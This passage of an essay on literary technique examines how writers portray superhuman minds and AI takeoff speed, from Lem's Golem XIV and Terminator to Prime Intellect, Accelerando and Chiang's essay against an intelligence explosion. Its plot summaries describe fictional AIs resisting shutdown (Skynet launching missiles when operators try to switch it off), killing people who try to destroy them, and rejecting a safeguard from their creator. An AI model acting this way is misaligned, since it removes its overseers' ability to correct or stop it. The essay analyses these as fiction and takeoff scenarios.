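These are mostly choices about point of view. After choosing one, a writer still has to persuade the reader that the greater mind is there, and some have done this by letting it speak in its own words.

### Telling it from the inside

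In Chiang's "Understand" (1991), Leon Greco nearly drowns, and doctors treat his damaged brain with an experimental drug called hormone K. The drug regenerates his neurons and then makes him far more intelligent than he was before the accident. Leon narrates the story, so the reader depends on his account of what is happening to him.

In Ted Chiang's "Understand," Leon at first only remembers more and thinks more sharply, which any reader can imagine. Then he gains control of his bodily functions and evades the CIA. Readers can easily follow the escape because it is a puzzle with a solution, and Chiang had as long as he liked to construct it. In the last stage, Leon perceives gestalts, whole patterns where other people see separate parts, and he invents a language to help him think. Chiang has to describe this language in English, which it is supposed to surpass, so from then on Leon can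 only tell readers that his thoughts are beyond theirs, without showing them any of those thoughts.

Keyes had an easier task in "Flowers for Algernon", in which a medical treatment also makes a man more intelligent. Charlie Gordon starts out as a janitor with an intellectual disability, and his early reports are full of spelling mistakes that later disappear. The improving spelling shows his progress while he is catching up with the reader. But a writer's style can't show a mind above the writer's own level, so once Charlie has passed the reader, Keyes also has to rely on reported achievements, such as the languages Charlie learns.

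Chiang makes up for this in two ways. First, he describes physical pain, which readers can feel even when they can't follow Leon's thoughts. A set of *notes on Ted Chiang's Understand* draws attention to Leon's fourth injection, which leaves him bruised from convulsions, with a bitten tongue and a throat raw from screaming. Second, Chiang gives Leon a rival, Reynolds, who has taken the same drug. The study guide SuperSummary contrasts Leon, who grows arrogant and uses his gifts for himself, with Reynolds, who seems to be his opposite. No ordinary person could threaten Leon by this point, so the story needs Reynolds to put him in danger. But readers can follow their quarrel because it is about what a gifted person owes to everybody else, which, like the warlocks' debate in *True Names*, doesn't require superhuman minds.

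Reynolds wins by speaking a single word, "understand", which sets off the collapse of Leon's mind. The word is also the story's title, and it does readers no harm. Chiang can't write a sentence that would affect readers as the word affects Leon, so he describes Leon as he recognises the attack and his mind fails. The blog post *Understand by Ted Chiang* (2017) notes that the story ends on a repetition of "dissolving", and asks whether Leon is dying or only becoming an ordinary mortal again. Readers can't find out, because Leon was the only witness.

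*Dissecting the Neuroscience Behind Ted Chiang's Understand*, a post on a Bowdoin College course site, questions whether hormone K would produce great intelligence in the way Chiang explains. This matters little to the technique, since any cause could start the growth in Leon's intelligence. Chiang later wrote an essay for the *New Yorker* called "Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter".

### A lecture to inferiors

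The Polish writer Stanisław Lem let a superhuman machine speak at much greater length in *Golem XIV*, publishing the first part in 1973 and the complete version in 1981. In *Imaginary Magnitude*, Lem presents the machine through invented documents: a foreword by an admiring scientist at MIT, a hostile introduction from the military side, instructions for visitors, two of the machine's lectures, and an afterword from 2047.

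In Lem's future, the United States wants to surpass the Soviet Union in strategic thinking, as it once tried to in missiles. Its engineers breed successive generations of machine minds on the federal computer network at night, when demand is low. They build obedience into the machines the way evolution builds urges into animals. When a professor warns that a sufficiently advanced machine could question every value its makers had instilled, officials set out to discredit him. Golem XII then refuses to work with a general after measuring his intelligence. Golem XIV, asked to help with the annual plans for nuclear attack, announces that it has no interest in Pentagon doctrine or in America's position in the world, and it doesn't give way when the staff threaten to dismantle it. A still more powerful machine, Honest Annie (short for "annihilator"), stops answering anyone after completing nine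 months of education. The government has spent $276 billion on "a set of luminal philosophers", so called because they run on light, and the Pentagon lends Golem and Annie to MIT.

Lem gives several reasons why the lectures show so little of Golem's mind. The foreword explains that much of what Golem said is unpublishable because nobody living could understand it. When it talks to people, it has to be careful, like a trained elephant playing with them. A panel in the conference room shows how much of the machine is taking part in the discussion, usually between a tenth and a hundredth. Golem opens its first lecture by promising images and parables, which its audience needs but it doesn't. It has no lungs, so it learned from calculations that gases exist. If the lectures fall short of what a superhuman mind might say, readers can therefore put this down to Golem simplifying for its audience.

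Lem's approach is ingenious, but a little too convenient. *Golem XIV*, a page on his official website, Lem.pl, quotes him as saying that many of the machine's views on the accidental creation of man are his own, "only expressed with more emphasis and pathos". He did not share its view that human emotions are redundant, but much of Golem's superiority is still Lem's own thinking, stated more forcefully. This gives readers actual ideas to think about, whereas Leon Greco mostly assures them that he is having some. But readers can also judge Golem's ideas, and they will think less of Golem if they find them weak.

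Lem anticipated such criticism in the afterword, where one of Golem's former colleagues reports what critics said about its last lecture. They called its attack on love irrational and its argument about the place of intelligence in the universe tangled. They also complained that it spent too long on details at the start and squeezed enormous subjects into single sentences at the end. The colleague replies that the lecture was a farewell, addressed partly to one man in the room, and that this explains its odd pace. Lem is criticizing his own book and answering the criticism, though readers may not find the answers more convincing than the complaints.

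At 2:10 in the morning, a few hours after the farewell lecture, both machines briefly draw more power. Golem uses ninety percent of its permitted supply for nine minutes, then stops drawing power, and neither machine responds again. Most experts who examine them think the machines damaged themselves on purpose so that nobody could revive them. The colleague can't say whether they set off on some invisible journey or failed while trying to become something greater. The public soon forgets them, and he finds the gallery above Golem's remains empty.

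Golem explains itself to an audience, which makes it partly comprehensible, so Lem needed a second machine, Annie, that never speaks. Golem tries several times to communicate with Annie, gets disappointing results, and continues to regard it as an unsolved problem. Some of the MIT scientists think that man, Golem and Annie are three ascending levels of intellect. Readers have already seen how far Golem is above its audience, so they can imagine another step of the same kind without a description of Annie's mind.

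### The people left behind

Chiang (2000) left the superior minds out of "Catching crumbs from the table", a one-page story in the scientific journal *Nature*. Black Gate's *Birthday Reviews* records that he retitled it "The Evolution of Human Science" for his 2002 collection. He wrote it as an editorial in a journal that last received a report of original research twenty-five years ago. "Metahumans", whose parents chose a gene therapy for them before their brains began to form, now do all the new science. They share it by digital neural transfer, which ordinary brains can't receive.

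Human scientists have taken up hermeneutics, the art of interpretation. Some decipher metahuman papers in translation, and the editor proudly reports that experiments have confirmed a reading of some decade-old publications on genetics. Others take metahuman appliances apart to learn how they work. The newest group studies metahuman laboratories from a distance, including a giant collider under the Gobi Desert that gives off a puzzling pattern of neutrinos. They observe it with a portable neutrino detector, another metahuman device they don't understand.

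That detail about the detector makes the gap between the two kinds of mind vivid without describing a single metahuman thought. Chiang can do this because a research community has methods, standards and a sense of progress, which let a reader see how small its progress is and how much it doesn't know. The blog post 4gravitons' *Science as Hermeneutics* (2020) calls the arrangement "oddly familiar", which suggests that Chiang didn't have to exaggerate much.

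The editor who narrates Chiang's story mentions critics who compare the work to Native Americans researching bronze smelting when European steel tools are readily available. He answers that humans are not competing with metahumans and are in no danger of extinction. He also argues that metahumans might overlook a treatment that could gradually raise an ordinary mind to their level, because their advantages make them unaware of human concerns. He may be right, but a proud man in his position would also want to believe this. Chiang doesn't have to settle whether the editor is right, because the claim belongs to a character with a reason to make it. If an all-knowing narrator made the same claim, it would be a plot hole, since these supposedly incomprehensible minds would have missed something that a human editor thought of.

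This technique removes most of the drama. Nothing happens in the story, nobody is in danger, and scientists will feel the loss more sharply than other people. Parents who chose the therapy must either watch their child grow incomprehensible to them or cut the child off from its own kind. A novelist would have started with this family tragedy, but the story covers it in two sentences.

### A mind in the bloodstream

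Greg Bear set the change inside the human body in *Blood Music*, a story he published in *Analog* in 1983 and expanded into a novel in 1985. His scientist, Vergil Ulam, has the same surname as the mathematician who recorded von Neumann's remark about a singularity. Vergil alters some of his own white blood cells so that they can compute. When his employers tell him to destroy the work, he injects the cells into himself. The cells become intelligent as a group, begin to rebuild him, and go on to transform most of the people in North America.

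Bear's cells have a different starting point from the superhuman minds in the other stories, because they have to discover that they live inside somebody. Space is a difficult idea for them, since they know distance only as differences in the concentration of chemicals. Here Bear does give some sense of an alien way of thinking. He bases it on the senses the cells have and lack, so he doesn't have to be more intelligent than he is.

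The reader also knows what a body is supposed to look like, so Bear can show what the cells are doing long before anyone knows why. But the book could then become a story about disease, and a reader may fear the infection and forget the intelligence. Bear guards against this by having the cells improve their host at first, which a plague wouldn't do. As the Encyclopedia notes, he then uses people who are immune to the transformation as witnesses. They can describe the altered world but are the people least able to explain it, so the later part of the book returns to a human view from outside.

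### Departure

In Spike Jonze's film *Her* (2013), a lonely man named Theodore Twombly falls in love with Samantha, his computer's operating system. She has no body, so their relationship consists of talk. Late in the film, he asks whether she is talking to anyone else, and she says she is talking to 8,316 others. She is in love with 641 of them. Film Colossus, which gives both figures, explains that they hurt Theodore so much because he believed he was Samantha's only person, and from his point of view she has more or less confessed to cheating.

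In the film *Her*, Samantha tells Theodore that she is talking to 8,316 others and is in love with 641 of them. Those two numbers convey what might otherwise take several speeches to explain. Until then, the audience has heard one charming voice giving one man its full attention, and has had little reason to think of Samantha as anything except a person without a body. Her voice doesn't change in this scene, but the audience has to revise everything it has already heard. The second number is the cleverer choice because it means she loves about one in thirteen of those she talks to, which is too many for a human but few enough that the word "love" still means something.

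In Spike Jonze's *Her*, Samantha leaves with the other operating systems. She compares her life with Theodore to a book she loves but now reads so slowly that the spaces between the words are almost infinite. The speech expresses her speed well, but speed is the easier kind of superhumanity to convey, and Jonze doesn't show what she finds in those spaces. Jollimore (2015) takes the title of *This Endless Space* from this speech and uses the film to ask whether a simulation of romantic love would be as good as the real thing and, if not, what it would lack.

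Departure is a popular ending because it explains why the world still looks normal and lets an author suggest greatness without depicting it, as Lem also did. It is also the gentlest way for people to be unready, since they lose only the company of something they had come to depend on. But in *Her*, the thousands of independent superhuman minds leave, so nobody has to decide what to do about them, and Theodore only has to cope with a broken heart, a problem people already know how to handle.

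### Was Campbell right?

The best-known reply to Campbell's rejection of Vinge's story is an idea from the theory of AI that people often call Vingean uncertainty. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the risks of AI, explains it with chess. A weak player can't predict a grandmaster's moves, because if he could, he would play just as well himself. Yet he can predict with great confidence that he will lose.

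A weak chess player can be confident that a grandmaster will win because he knows what she is trying to do and has good evidence that she can do it. A writer who gives readers the same two things can show the situation before and after a machine acts and leave out its reasoning. Lem does this in the afterword to *Golem XIV*, where a secret group called the Hussites tries to blow up both machines with a truck full of dynamite. On one attempt the brakes jam, and on another the radio transmitter fails. Then the two people in charge of the night's operation come down with meningitis, an exploding gas tank burns their replacements, and finally the dynamite goes off during loading and kills four of the group. By the third attempt, the reader knows that the plan will fail but not how. Lem never explains how a computer gives somebody meningitis, which would be hard to do.

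The chess argument doesn't cover everything Vinge had in mind. The grandmaster's moves are hard to foresee, but she can explain them after the game and the weak player will follow most of the explanation. No explanation would work for Vinge's goldfish. Chess players also agree on what counts as winning, whereas Chiang's scientists don't know what the collider under the Gobi Desert is for, so they couldn't tell a successful experiment from a failed one. If we can't understand a mind's goals, predicting that it will achieve them doesn't help us foresee what we will see happen.

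Pawel Frelik, a scholar of science fiction, discusses this weakness in the Los Angeles Review of Books. If writers accept Vinge's opaque wall across the future, he argues, each vision of what lies behind it "becomes as good as any other", and singularity fiction can contain both the most and the least disciplined reasoning in the field. This seems right about prediction, since no evidence available before the singularity could favour one vision over another. It is less convincing about fiction, because stories set after the singularity can still contradict themselves or what their authors established earlier, and readers notice when they do.

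Frelik reviewed *Digital Rapture* (2012), an anthology of singularity stories, and was surprised by how few of them conveyed any real strangeness. He thought that writers struggled to make the new world alien while keeping it comprehensible. He also reviewed *The Rapture of the Nerds*, a comic novel by Cory Doctorow and Stross in which the hero's virtual self can adjust his moods and mental faculties with sliders. Frelik wondered whether a world like that can support emotional depth or meaningful conflict. A character who can turn down his grief has much less to lose, which may be why so many writers give their superhuman characters ordinary feelings.

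James Wallace Harris calls Campbell's rejection silly in a March 2025 post on his blog, Classics of Science Fiction. He points out that Campbell had already published stories about space travel decades before NASA, stories about atomic bombs before 1945, and A. E. van Vogt's *Slan*, a novel about superhumans. *Slan* is an awkward example for Campbell. The comparison with space travel is weaker, because a writer has to think a thought to write it down but doesn't have to fly to describe a flight.

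Harris takes a better argument from *An Immense World*, the science journalist Ed Yong's book about animal senses. We may not be able to imagine being a dog, but we can study what a dog can smell and hear, and work out a good deal about its world. A writer could likewise decide what a superhuman perceives and reason from there, much as Bear did with his cells. Harris then looks to living people for examples that writers could use. Some people can distinguish colours that others can't, and the artist Stephen Wiltshire draws detailed cities from memory after a helicopter ride.

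All of this produces very able human beings. Harris agrees, and predicts that at best we will get something like the film *Gattaca*, where people with selected genes get the good jobs. The transformed humans in Arthur C. Clarke's *Childhood's End* and *2001* are much further from us, and Harris finds them almost impossible to imagine. He says they leave little to speculate about realistically. Campbell told Vinge something similar, and he was right about the thoughts of such minds.

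### Spite and stupid mistakes

Many of these stories fail because the author says that no human being can understand the machine, then has it gloat, nurse a grudge, or explain its plan to the hero while he edges towards the switch. Readers understand this behaviour easily because they have seen it in people. Spite is a particularly bad choice of motive because it is so familiar and seldom helps anyone get what they want. A mistake by the machine does even more damage. If readers can see what it should have done, so could the people in the story, and their defeat starts to look like the author's decision.

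Lem comes close to both failures with the Hussites. Honest Annie kills four people but sends no message to the survivors. A single villainous message would have made it a cartoon. The afterword's narrator, who believes that Annie was responsible, compares it to a man at his desk who chases flies away and swats them when they keep coming back, without hating them or wondering about their reasons.

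A physicist among the Hussites notices that the accidents keep getting more violent. When someone marks them on a map, each is farther from the Institute than the last, and he concludes that they aren't accidents. This looks like a mistake on Annie's part, because a mind that can arrange all this should be able to hide it. Lem's narrator says that Golem would have stopped the group so subtly that they would never have suspected anything, but Annie didn't care whether they noticed. An author could excuse almost any blunder this way, and the excuse would be unconvincing if Lem had invented Annie's indifference at this point. But he had established it long before, when Annie finished its education and stopped answering the people who built it.

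## How fast do the machines pull ahead, and what makes the speed believable?

A reader who accepts that a machine has outgrown its makers will still want to know how long the makers had to stop it. Writers on AI use the word *takeoff* for the period in which machines go from roughly human ability to far beyond it. A fast takeoff lasts hours to months, and a slow one lasts years or decades. The usual cause is recursive self-improvement, in which an AI improves the AI that will make the next improvement, as in Good's intelligence explosion.

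Stories differ widely on how long the machines take to pull ahead. In James Cameron's film *Terminator 2* (1991), a military computer called Skynet does it in less than a month. The computer in Roger Williams's novel *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect* (1994) needs one afternoon. In Charles Stross's *Accelerando* (2005) the change takes several decades, and the rogue program in Vinge's *True Names* grows for about ten years before it nearly wins.

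| Work | The clock starts when | People lose control when | Time between | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Prime Intellect* | The computer works out a new physics | It disables the world's nuclear weapons | A few hours | Each step shorter than the last |
| *Terminator 2* | The military switches Skynet on | Skynet starts a nuclear war | 25 days | Steady doubling, at an unknown rate |
| *True Names* | The NSA abandons a small security program | The program has nearly taken over the world's computers (people stop it) | About ten years | Not stated |
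| *Accelerando* | Lobsters living in a computer ask a man for help | Machine descendants take the inner planets apart | Several decades | Steady doubling that later levels off |

These times depend a lot on when you start counting. In the first *Terminator* film (1984), a soldier from the future says that Skynet decided humanity's fate in a microsecond, but he is counting only the decision. The afternoon in Williams's story comes nearly two years after a chip company first approached the computer's inventor, and after the computer had been a television celebrity for about a month. A very fast takeoff can still follow years in which everybody could see the machines getting better.

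### Three growth curves

Ability has no agreed unit, but suppose it had one and we could watch it double. If the first doubling takes 12 months and each later one takes half as long as the one before, the total time is

12 + 6 + 3 + 1.5 + 0.75 + … = 24 months.

If the machines' ability first doubles in 12 months, and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before, the total time never exceeds 24 months. After ten doublings, ability has grown 1,024-fold and about seventeen hours remain for all the rest. This is a singularity in the mathematical sense, because the curve goes to infinity on a definite date.

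The steps can shrink more slowly than that and still add up to a finite time. If each doubling takes a fraction *r* of the time of the one before, and the first takes *T*, the total is *T* / (1 − *r*). With a first doubling of 12 months and each step a tenth shorter than the last, the curve starts much more gently but still goes to infinity after 120 months, or ten years.

If the doubling time instead stays fixed at four months, ability grows eightfold in a year, 64-fold in two years and about a billionfold in ten, but it never reaches infinity. At any point, ability has grown eightfold over the past year and will grow eightfold again over the next.

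The third possibility is that each step takes longer than the last. Suppose the first doubling takes one year, the second two and the third four. Ability reaches twice its starting level after one year, four times after three years and eight times after seven. It rises by about the same amount every year, so the percentage gain keeps falling. Growth can also reach a ceiling if the gains shrink. A machine that improves itself by a half, then a quarter, then an eighth, and so on for ever, never becomes two and a half times as able as it was at the start.

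People living through the first year of such a process would have trouble telling which curve they were on. Suppose ability doubles in the first 12 months. If the next doubling also takes 12 months, ability will be four times the original at the end of the second year. If it takes 24 months, ability will be about three times the original. If each doubling takes half as long as the one before, the curve will reach infinity by the end of that year. A story about people who are not ready can use this, since a careful observer could look at the same figures as everybody else and honestly expect a quiet second year.

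No physical machine could follow the first curve to its end, because even a very fast computer needs some time and material for each improvement. A writer who chooses that curve has to decide what stops the machine, or end the story before it stops.

### Skynet's twenty-five days

In the film *Terminator 2*, a reprogrammed killer robot (Arnold Schwarzenegger) gives Skynet's dates in a short speech. The military hands strategic defence over to Skynet on 4 August 1997, and it becomes self-aware at 2:14 a.m. on 29 August. When its frightened operators try to shut it down, Skynet fires missiles at Russia, expecting the Russian counterattack to destroy them. *Terminator 2* (Cox, 1997), an essay on the published screenplay, quotes Sarah Connor's opening narration, which also gives the date 29 August and puts the number of dead at three billion.

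The film explains the speed only by saying that Skynet learns at a "geometric rate", a phrase that Garden of Memory's *Judgment Day* (2025) picks out in a post for the anniversary of the war that never came. The phrase conveys very little, however terrifying it sounds. A quantity grows geometrically if it multiplies by the same factor in each equal stretch of time, and Cameron doesn't give the factor. Skynet's growth would be geometric whether its ability doubled every day, every week or every year. If it doubled every day, Skynet would be about 33 million times as able after 25 days. If it doubled every week, Skynet would be about 12 times as able by then, and if it doubled every year, only about five per cent more able.

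The short time is believable because Skynet has so little left to do. The air force has already fitted its stealth bombers with computers from Cyberdyne, the company that builds Skynet, and they fly perfectly without crews. When Skynet decides to fight, it already controls the missiles. The 25 days would be much harder to believe if it first had to invent weapons, build factories and hide both from the police.

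Cameron also gives an odd explanation for the earlier part of the climb. Cyberdyne's head scientist, Miles Dyson, bases his revolutionary processor on the broken chip of a robot that Skynet sent back from the future. The hardest step therefore has no inventor, because Dyson copies it from a machine that his own work leads to. The screenwriters don't have to explain how anyone could make such an advance, so we can't learn from the film how quickly real researchers might make one.

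Cox describes a scene that Cameron filmed but cut, in which Dyson's wife reminds him that he promised to take the children to a water park, and he replies that he can't stop because his work is going so well. The scene would have shown the slow period of human work before the 25 days, when the person who could most easily have stopped the project was enjoying the work too much to stop.

The speed looks far less convincing once the war begins. According to the first film, the human resistance breaks Skynet's defences in 2029, 32 years after the missiles fly. Doubling its ability only once a year would have made Skynet about four billion times as able by then, yet it loses to guerrillas. A fairly good explanation is that nuclear war destroys chip factories along with cities, so Skynet may have bombed its own means of improvement. But this explanation isn't in the films, and the geometric rate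 plays no further part in the story after it leads to the war.

Later directors kept the speed but showed it differently. In *Terminator 3* (2003), Skynet spreads across the internet disguised as a computer virus. The SF Encyclopedia's *Terminator 3* entry describes the film's AIs as the accidental creation of Robert Brewster, the general in charge of Skynet. When his staff ask Skynet to remove the virus, it turns their own robots on them. The heroes fight their way to a bunker to blow up the central computer and discover that there isn't one. By the time anyone looks for it, Skynet has already copied itself to thousands of other computers, so it doesn't need to think quickly.

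*Terminator Genisys* (2015) shows Skynet's growth by casting successively older actors in the role. Skynet appears as a hologram of a boy of about ten, then a teenager, then a young man of eighteen, and finally an adult played by Matt Smith. It also boasts that it evolves in seconds, whereas primates took millions of years. The audience understands at once that Skynet is growing impossibly fast. But every stage is a human one, so the casting shows only how quickly Skynet reaches the level of a grown man.

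### One afternoon in Silicon Valley

Williams explained the speed much more carefully. An inventor named Lawrence has spent years on computers that each contain up to six million small processors, and he knows that communication between the processors slows them down. Nine-tenths of the circuitry in the largest machine only carries messages between processors, and most of the processors are busy no more than fifteen per cent of the time and spend the rest waiting for a free line. Then a company called ChipTec offers him chips that communicate faster than light.

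The company's representative expects a tenfold improvement. Lawrence immediately says a hundredfold, and the figures in the text nearly support him. Keeping every processor working all the time would improve the machine almost sevenfold, and turning the circuitry that carried messages into processors could improve it another tenfold, for a total of about 67 times. Few readers will do this calculation, but the passage reads as though someone worked out the numbers.

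The new machine, Prime Intellect, has ten million processors and takes more than eleven months to assemble. The afternoon that changes the world then runs roughly as follows:

1. Lawrence shows the computer some test data about the faster-than-light effect. In less than a minute it finds the mistake in quantum mechanics that a team of researchers had missed for years, and it learns to move matter at a distance.
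2. It practises on Lawrence's briefcase, which it lifts half a metre above a table and then drops, because it forgot about gravity.
3. It tries to save a dying patient in a nearby hospital and finds that it can't study medicine and keep her alive at the same time. It needs more processors.
4. It copies its own circuits into a rejected silicon crystal that it finds at the back of the building. This takes nearly fifteen minutes, and checking the result takes another five. The crystal is almost ten times as powerful as the original computer.
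5. More such blocks appear over the lawn outside, first enough to fill the square and then two further layers, during a conversation between Lawrence and two men from the military.
6. One of the men calls in a nuclear strike. The computer has already scanned the planet and replaced everything radioactive.

A tenfold gain in twenty minutes is a doubling about every six minutes, and the later blocks arrive faster than the first, so Williams is using the first curve, in which each step is shorter than the last. He makes the steps easy to follow. At each stage the machine lacks one particular thing, first data, then practice, then silicon, then a medical encyclopaedia, and the reader sees how it gets each one. The falling briefcase also helps a good deal, because a machine that makes a beginner's mistake and corrects it a moment later seems to be learning rather than just doing what the author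 wants.

The people act more slowly than the machine. Lawrence spends several minutes dictating safeguards to it, one at a time. It accepts two but rejects the third, a ban on altering anyone's surroundings without permission, because that rule conflicts with its duty to save lives. By then it is already working on the dying patient. The humans are not stupid, and two of them think of cutting the power almost at once, but they argue about it until it is too late.

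Williams openly treats the physics as magic. The first crystal draws nearly a megawatt, which would melt it in a fraction of a second if the new effect had to obey the laws of thermodynamics. The same exemption removes every real obstacle to a takeoff in an afternoon, such as heat, power, raw material and manufacturing. In *Prime Intellect and the Singularity*, an essay he added to the novel's website by 2002, Williams gives one piece of practical advice about the accident in his plot, which is not to build experimental AIs out of faster-than-light chips.

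In that essay he also says he expects a real singularity to level off much lower, because a very intelligent machine may find powers that we have overlooked but can't use powers that don't exist. He thinks a real one would look more like his short story "Passages in the Void", in which the machines are entirely friendly but have too little knowledge and control, and humanity dies out because of a mistake. He therefore rejects the speed of his own most famous scene, and his reasons are good, because without the magic chips each step in the list above would have to wait for a delivery.

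### The decades of *Accelerando*

Stross published the nine stories that make up *Accelerando* separately between June 2001 and December 2004. Kirkus Reviews calls the book a "fix-up", the trade term for a novel assembled from existing stories. Stross arranged the stories in three groups of three, the first two titled "Slow Takeoff" and "Point of Inflexion". Each group roughly follows one generation of the same family: Manfred Macx, his daughter Amber and her son Sirhan.

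In the 2010s, Manfred wears a computer in his glasses and gives away business ideas to strangers, who get rich and repay him with favours. His former wife Pamela chases him round the world with an enormous bill for unpaid tax. In the first story, he gets a phone call from lobsters whose minds somebody has copied into a computer. They want to get away from human beings before things become any stranger. The call is the earliest sign of machine minds in the book, and Manfred treats it as one more odd request.

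People also lose their understanding of the economy gradually. In the second story Manfred notices that his reputation, which people can trade like a share, has risen two per cent. He finds that everyone else's has risen too, and wonders whether the world is having an honesty bubble. Manfred understands this economy better than anyone alive, yet even this small change puzzles him. The problem has grown several decades later, when the leading businesses in the solar system run on something called Economics 2.0, which no human mind can take part in without giving up the kind of consciousness that makes it human.

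Between scenes, Stross reports on the state of the world in the voice of a cheerful announcer. In the second story, he compares the processing power of the babies born each day with that of the microprocessors leaving the factories, and says that in another ten months the microprocessors will add more than the babies. About ten years after that, the solar system's processing power will pass one million instructions per second for every gram of its matter.

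That last measure is especially clever. A count of computers would have shown the same growth, but Stross divides by the mass of the whole solar system, so every planet counts as matter that isn't computing yet. When humanity's machine descendants take the inner planets apart and turn the material into computers that orbit the sun, they are raising the same number he has reported since the second story.

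Manfred himself suggested this in the first story. In a speech that the blogger lethargic_man quotes, he tells a stranger that people should use the small bodies first: "Dismantle the moon! Dismantle Mars!" He sounds brilliant but drunk. Decades later, other minds carry out the plan without him, and his family has to move to the outer planets to stay out of the way. The humans call these minds the Vile Offspring, which suggests that the family feels partly to blame.

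Steady doubling is enough to get Stross's book from the glasses to the planets, without anyone having to invent a new physics in a minute. The doubling just continues for longer than people are used to thinking about. Stross's announcer invokes Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a computer chip doubles about every two years. At that rate, thirty doublings take sixty years and multiply the starting figure by about a billion.

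The title "Point of Inflexion" may be a joke about this. On a growth curve, an inflexion point is where the line stops getting steeper and begins to flatten, although most people use the phrase to mean the opposite. Stross eventually lets the growth level off. When Amber's uploaded copy travels to another star, she finds a network built by an alien civilisation. The novel explains the galaxy's silence by saying that minds of this kind stay close to their own star, where signals travel quickly between them. Light is too slow to keep them connected over longer distances, so any journey would cut them off from almost everything they think with. Stross keeps the speed of light as a limit, whereas Williams removed it so that the change in his story could happen in an afternoon.

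His method works because he changes only a few things at a time. lethargic_man observes that the technology moves ahead of the present day between the first two stories, in a transition "so seamless that you have to look hard to notice", and that this keeps happening through the book. The family quarrels also help, because Pamela is still pursuing her relatives when hardly anything else from the first chapter survives. Manfred keeps upgrading his robot cat as a hobby, and it gets a little more intelligent in each generation until it has been managing the family for years. Readers accept a superhuman cat by the end because they have known it since it was a toy.

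In the third story, a thief in Edinburgh steals Manfred's glasses, which held so much of his memory that he wanders about with only a faint idea of who he is. Stross uses the loss to show how far Manfred has already changed, as Vinge did when Pollack lost his powers in *True Names*. This device suits a slow takeoff particularly well, because people who gain a little ability each year may not notice how much they depend on it until they lose it.

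The statistics in *Accelerando* make the pace feel real, but they aren't evidence that a mind is emerging. The announcer counts instructions per second, and Stross lets the reader assume that enough of them will amount to a mind. Vinge's 1993 timetable rested on the same assumption about hardware. If more computing power gave us only faster accounting and better films, the announced figures could all come true with the planets still intact.

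### Chiang's case against the explosion

Chiang thinks this whole class of stories rests on a mistake. He made the case in his March 2021 *New Yorker* essay, "Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter". Its subtitle, as listed in Locus' *Blinks* (2021), includes the prediction that the singularity "will probably never come". Olsen, in *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show*, describes the essay as arguing that some of the supposed dangers of AI are unfounded.

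Chiang begins with St Anselm, who argued in the eleventh century that God must exist because he is by definition the greatest thing we can conceive, and a God who existed would be greater than one who didn't. Most philosophers reply that you can't define something into existence. Chiang thinks Good's argument has a similar fault, because Good derives the runaway from a definition.

Chiang then looks for real cases of a mind that made itself more intelligent, and finds none. Very intelligent people can't raise their own intelligence by thinking hard about it, and we have no reason to suppose that a machine of human ability would do better. Some believers in the intelligence explosion answer that a system might improve itself without fully understanding how it works. Chiang says this assumes that minds have hidden knobs for intelligence that someone clever enough could find.

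His best technical example is the compiler, a program that translates what a programmer writes into instructions a computer can run. A good compiler produces fast programs, and since a compiler is itself a program, it can compile its own code to produce a faster version of itself. Doing this again produces exactly the same compiler, because the first pass already made every improvement the program can make. The self-improvement stops after one step, even sooner than on the fading curve.

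Chiang does believe in one kind of recursive improvement. People invented writing, numerals, printing and computers, and each invention made it easier to produce the next. The inventors didn't become more intelligent, but their inventions helped other people invent more. He concludes that the process happens across a whole civilisation, never inside one individual, and needs a great many minds.

Several readers replied to Chiang. *Why Computers Probably Will Make Themselves Smarter* says he shows a layman's understanding of AI. Its author claims to know more about AI than the average person but expects to get some things wrong. The criticism may be fair, but it doesn't answer Chiang's point about compilers. *Until Its Time Comes* mostly agrees with Chiang, including his point about civilisation. It objects to one assumption, which its author thinks undermines the whole essay, and replies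 that there is more than one way to reach the same goal.

The best reply also starts from what Chiang concedes, that improvement comes from a community of inventors who build on each other's work. Machines could join that community. A laboratory can run thousands of copies of an AI system at once, and each copy can read what the others have written. Each copy only has to help design the next system, not make itself more intelligent. Chiang's civilisation would continue to improve itself as before, but more and more of its members would work at the speed of computers and improve with each generation.

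The compiler stops improving after one step because it always translates the same text according to the same rules. AI researchers keep changing what they work with by trying new training methods, collecting new data and designing new chips. A machine that could do those jobs would not run out of improvements merely because it had applied one to itself.

This reply shows that an explosion could happen by Chiang's own route, but not that it will, because a community can also find each discovery harder than the last. We need measurements to decide between the curves, and some now exist.

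### What the measurements show

One popular measure is the length of task an AI system can complete. Researchers time skilled people on a set of tasks and find the length at which the system succeeds about half the time. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that this length was doubling roughly every four months. If that pace held, a system that can manage a one-hour task today would manage an eight-hour task in a year and a 64-hour task in two.

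This doesn't mean that intelligence doubles every four months. A task that takes a person twice as long may just have more steps, and succeeding half of the time isn't good enough for most jobs. A single doubling time also isn't enough to show whether the doublings are getting faster. That would take a series of doublings, each clearly shorter than the last, with enough of them to rule out luck.

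A second measure comes closer to recursive self-improvement. In a September 2026 post about the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude "led" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than one per cent in February. People still supervised the work, and the company's own models made the ratings, so an outsider should treat the number with caution. Even so, it is hard to reconcile with the title of Chiang's essay, because computers are now doing a noticeable part of the work of making computers more intelligent.

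Anthropic has not seen the explosion, however. Its *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5*, also from September 2026, reports no sustained doubling of the pace of progress that it could attribute to AI. The two findings are consistent. If a laboratory's work is a single queue of jobs and machines do 26 per cent of it instantly, people still have to do the other 74 per cent at their usual speed. The whole queue then takes 74 per cent as long as before, so progress is about 1.35 times as fast, which is well short of double.

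If machines did half of the work instantly, the pace of research would double. At 90 per cent it would be ten times the original, and at 99 per cent a hundred times. The real gains would be smaller, since machines take time too, and an experiment that needs a month of computing takes a month whoever runs it. But the pattern lets a novelist write a sudden takeoff without inventing impossibly fast chips. For most of the story, the machines take over one job after another and the laboratory gets only a little quicker. The pace then jumps when they take over the last few jobs, which everyone had assumed were too small to matter.

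## Why are the people in these stories not ready?

A sudden jump in ability leaves people little time to respond, but it doesn't explain why they hadn't prepared. Authors usually give one of five explanations:

- A safeguard works as its designers intended, and also keeps them from stopping the machine.
- Regulators watch the machines, but a machine gets round them.
- People ban the machines only after a disaster.
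- The change comes too suddenly for anyone to respond.
- One person does something reckless or malicious.

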